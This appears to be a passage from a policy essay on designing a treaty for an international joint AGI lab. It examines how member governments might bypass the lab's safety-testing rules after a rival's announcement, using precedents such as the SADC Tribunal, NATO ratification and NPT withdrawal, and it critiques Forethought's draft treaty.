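When national parliaments must ratify amendments, the changes take longer and every opposition party learns of them. Ratification may still take only weeks if parliaments are as alarmed as their governments. NATO's thirty members signed the protocol for Finland's accession on 5 July 2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Canada ratified it that day, the US took about five weeks, and 28 members had ratified it within twelve weeks. Hungary and Turkey held out until the following spring for reasons of their own. Governments can also avoid the delay by applying an amendment provisionally from the day they sign it, which Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows. The founders should rule this out in the treaty. If all the members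 ignored the ban, only their own courts could stop them.

Fixed terms protect officials from dismissal, but members can still let a term end and appoint nobody. The Tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a bloc of states that includes Zimbabwe and South Africa, ruled against Zimbabwe for seizing farms. In 2010 the members blocked the reappointment or replacement of the Tribunal's judges (Bates 2020, *Law Society of South Africa and Others v. President of the Republic*). This left it with too few judges to sit, although nobody had amended its treaty. In 2014 South Africa and other members signed a protocol that would bar individuals from bringing cases.

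The law society and several Zimbabwean farmers sued in South Africa. In 2018 the country's Constitutional Court held that President Jacob Zuma had acted unlawfully by taking part, partly because the heads of state had ignored the treaty's amendment procedure. It ordered his successor to withdraw South Africa's signature, and he did. A Tanzanian court then told its government to cooperate in appointing new judges. So national courts can hold a government to an amendment procedure even when every other government is willing to skip it. But this took eight years, and the Tribunal was still not sitting when Bates wrote.

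The Tribunal might have stayed open if one sentence in its treaty had kept each judge in office until a successor took over. The treaty rules for the court of ECOWAS, the West African bloc, do this, and when members delayed appointments for several years, the old judges went on hearing cases. A joint lab's founders could give the head of the safety authority the same protection. They could also fix the authority's budget for several years as a share of what the lab spends on computing. Members who wanted to cut its funding would then have to withhold money they owed, which auditors would notice within a year. They might withhold it anyway, as the US often has with its UN dues.

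Thresholds fixed in advance prevent arguments about whether a model is dangerous enough to need a test. Hastings-Woodhouse would require reports from the project's engineers at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on a fixed list. She notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set the increase that triggers new tests at two, four and six times respectively. The threshold for reporting should be well below the threshold for stopping, so that the warning comes before the decision on whether to stop. Members acting together could raise a threshold by amendment or have the lab stay just under it. Engineers would quickly notice the lab staying just under a threshold, but the public might not.

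A licence from the host country binds the members more tightly, because the council can't vote on it. The members would need the host's parliament to change the law, or its ministers to put pressure on the regulator. Changing the law is public but can be fast. After the invasion of Ukraine, Germany wanted new terminals for importing liquefied gas. A bill introduced in parliament on 10 May 2022 took effect on 1 June and let officials skip the usual environmental impact assessment for some terminals. A host that belonged to the joint lab would share the other members' alarm and have a similar reason to hurry. A host outside the treaty might not, but few governments would build their most valuable system in a country with no stake in it.

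Finally, the founders could write a closed emergency clause modeled on the human rights covenant's derogation article. It would let the members shorten the test of one model from ninety days to no fewer than forty-five, but it could never be used to release weights. The permission would lapse after ninety days. Before it took effect, an independent panel would have to examine the evidence about the rival and publish a summary of its findings. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a division inside a US project that would track adversaries' progress and prepare responses, including to an adversary that builds AGI. That would help with planning, but officials who track and respond to rivals shouldn't also judge whether a rival's progress justifies a shorter test. If a non-member appointed most of the panel, the members couldn't fill it with allies even if they all agreed. To shorten a test, they would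 have to persuade the panel, amend the clause or violate it.

### The same announcement under three treaties

Suppose the safety authority starts a ninety-day test on day 0, and a rival announces a stronger model that afternoon. By day 7 every member wants to stop testing and release on day 30.

Under the weakest of three possible treaties, the council can override the authority at once. The second delays an override until ninety days after the members publish their reasons. Under the strictest, the council has no power to override. The lab also needs a licence from the host country's regulator, which requires the full test, and a non-member has an irrevocable right to see the complete results before any release.

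| Treaty | What the members do | Release | Who knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override at once | Vote on day 7 | Day 30 | Council, management, safety authority |
| Published reasons and ninety days | Publish on day 7 and wait | Day 90, or day 97 if the authority refuses | Everyone, from day 7 |
| | Sign an amendment and apply it provisionally | Day 30 | Foreign ministries, and the public unless the text stays secret |
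| Host licence and non-member's right | Finish the test | Day 90 if the results satisfy the regulator, otherwise no date | Regulator and non-member |
| | Change the host's law and win the non-member's consent | Day 30 | Host's parliament and public, non-member |
| | Change the host's law and ignore the non-member | Day 30 | The same, and the non-member can protest or sue |

The dates for the quicker routes are estimates based on how fast governments have moved before. If the members took 17 days to agree an amendment, as in East Africa, they would reach day 24. If the host changed its law in three weeks, as Germany did, they would reach about day 28.

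Determined members can release on day 30 under all three treaties, but the treaties differ in how many other people those members must first win over or defy. In the five-member example, having to win over or defy more people would make an override less attractive to each member. That might be enough to stop members who were only moderately keen to hurry.

Under the treaty with published reasons, members who publish their reasons on day 7 can release on day 97 whatever the test has found, so the wait guarantees time for testing but does not make release depend on the results. The larger gap is that members can amend the treaty quickly. If the treaty also required parliaments to ratify amendments, and they took twelve weeks, as most did over Finland's accession to NATO, an amendment signed on day 24 would take effect on day 108, and the members would do better to wait for the test.

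Under the strictest treaty, the members could ignore a non-member that had only a legal right, and it would win its case years later, as Switzerland did. If it held a necessary part of the encrypted weights, that would close the last route in the table. The members would then have to offer it something, and a small country might accept a good offer of computing power.

### What Forethought's draft treaty allows

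Forethought's draft comes closest to the weakest of these treaties. It requires a two-thirds vote for amendments and other major decisions, whereas under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment doesn't bind a party that hasn't accepted it (Article 40). A cautious member of Forethought's lab could therefore be bound by changes to the testing rules that it had opposed.

The draft may even let the US amend the treaty alone. It doesn't specify whether nonvoting shares count toward the total. If they don't, and companies, which get no votes, buy all of the 23% open to later investors, the US would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, slightly more than two thirds. Adding the main proposal's six-founder condition to the treaty text would prevent this.

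Enforcing the agreement is another major decision. Since the US holds more than a third of the votes, nobody could enforce the treaty against it without its consent. By a two-thirds vote, members can also transfer the intellectual property in a model to a private company, so they could avoid the lab's testing by letting the company release the model. Members may train models with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project only with the project's approval and oversight. That approval isn't on the list of major decisions, so the US, which holds a simple majority, could presumably grant it to an American program.

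The draft has no exit clause, so under Article 56 a member could leave only if the founders had meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied it, and it would have to give at least twelve months' notice. The constitution of the World Health Organization has no exit clause either, but the US reserved the right to leave on a year's notice when it joined in 1948. President Trump used that right in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. A year is too long to help a member that wants to release a model next month, but all the members together could end the treaty at any time.

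The whole arrangement is also temporary. The members must agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI has arrived. The members might therefore renegotiate every safeguard during the most competitive years of the race.

The draft promises outside countries "in good standing" a share of the profits, and it promises that nobody will use the lab's AI to violate their sovereignty. These promises might count as rights of non-members under Article 36. But nothing in the text makes them irrevocable, and a two-thirds vote decides which countries are in good standing. An extra sentence or two in the draft would fill most of these gaps.

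### Leaving, or going round the lab

Members can escape all these safeguards by leaving and taking the model with them. A notice period helps only if the founders write it carefully. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, on the grounds that the other 89 days had already passed. A joint lab's treaty should restart the notice period after any suspension.

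A member might instead try to leave the treaty by claiming that the rival's advance was a fundamental change of circumstances. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows this only if the parties didn't foresee the change. If the treaty mentions competition from outside programs, members can't easily claim later that they didn't foresee it.

Members can also stay in the treaty and run the model in a national program, perhaps under a side agreement between two or three of them. Article 41 restricts such agreements but doesn't ban them, so the treaty should ban them. It should also apply the testing rules to the models and their weights wherever they are, rather than to the lab's buildings and staff. This wouldn't stop engineers from going home and using what they know, but building a comparable model from memory takes time, perhaps more than the test would have taken.

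No clause can stop all the members from leaving together. But they would have to leave openly, and each would have to explain why a rival's announced progress justified dissolving an institution it had told voters would keep them safe.

Strict rules may also provoke governments into destroying the body that applies them. According to Bates, some scholars read the SADC Tribunal's history this way, arguing that it had relied on an unconventional reading of the law to favour an unpopular group, white farmers, and that a more modest court might have survived. The ECOWAS court condemned clear abuses but declined to stretch its powers, and it survived a campaign by Gambia to restrict it.

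However, Alter et al. (2016), in *Backlash Against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa*, attribute the different outcomes to how strongly secretariats, civil society groups and regional parliaments mobilised to defend each court. The attacks failed in West Africa, partly succeeded in East Africa and largely succeeded in Southern Africa. This suggests founders should consider who would defend the safety authority, and give those people the information they would need. They could also keep the number of absolute rules small. An absolute ban on releasing untested weights might survive, but one on letting twenty of the lab's own researchers use a half-tested model probably wouldn't.

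### Binding governments that all agree

If nine elected governments agree on a shorter test, it is fair to ask why a panel of experts or a small foreign country should be able to stop them. The founders might reply that they agreed to the limits freely, but as Elster pointed out, most of the ministers bound by the limits are not the people who agreed to them.

A better reply is that most of the people a bad release could hurt have no vote in any of the nine countries. A non-member's right gives some of them a say, but only those in one country, which may use it to bargain for itself. Ratification is the easiest safeguard to defend on democratic grounds because it gives the decision to more elected politicians.

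The founders could also avoid binding members for ever by requiring a review of the testing rules every five years, on dates set in advance. At each review, an ordinary majority could change the rules from the following year. Between reviews, changes would need the slow procedure. The members would keep control of the rules but would usually reconsider them at a calmer time. If a rival made an announcement just before a review, the delay of a year would be the main protection.

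### If the rival really is close

The hardest objection to answer is that a delay may let a less careful developer take the lead. If a reckless rival really is three weeks from release, the members are right to hurry, and a treaty without an exception would do harm.

The closed emergency clause is meant for this case, but it depends on what evidence the panel can see. The panel can test the rival's model within weeks of its release, but by then the joint lab can no longer get there first. Before the release, the panel would depend on the members' own intelligence services. If the founders required evidence that anyone can check, the clause would come into use too late, and if they accepted the services' word, the members could trigger it whenever they liked.

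Member governments could narrow the gap by giving a few of the safety authority's examiners security clearances and access to the raw reports. The intelligence services would resist, and the arrangement would have to be in place before an alarm, while no government yet knew which reports it would want the others to believe. Even then, the examiners might read everything and still not be able to tell whether the rival was three weeks or a year away.
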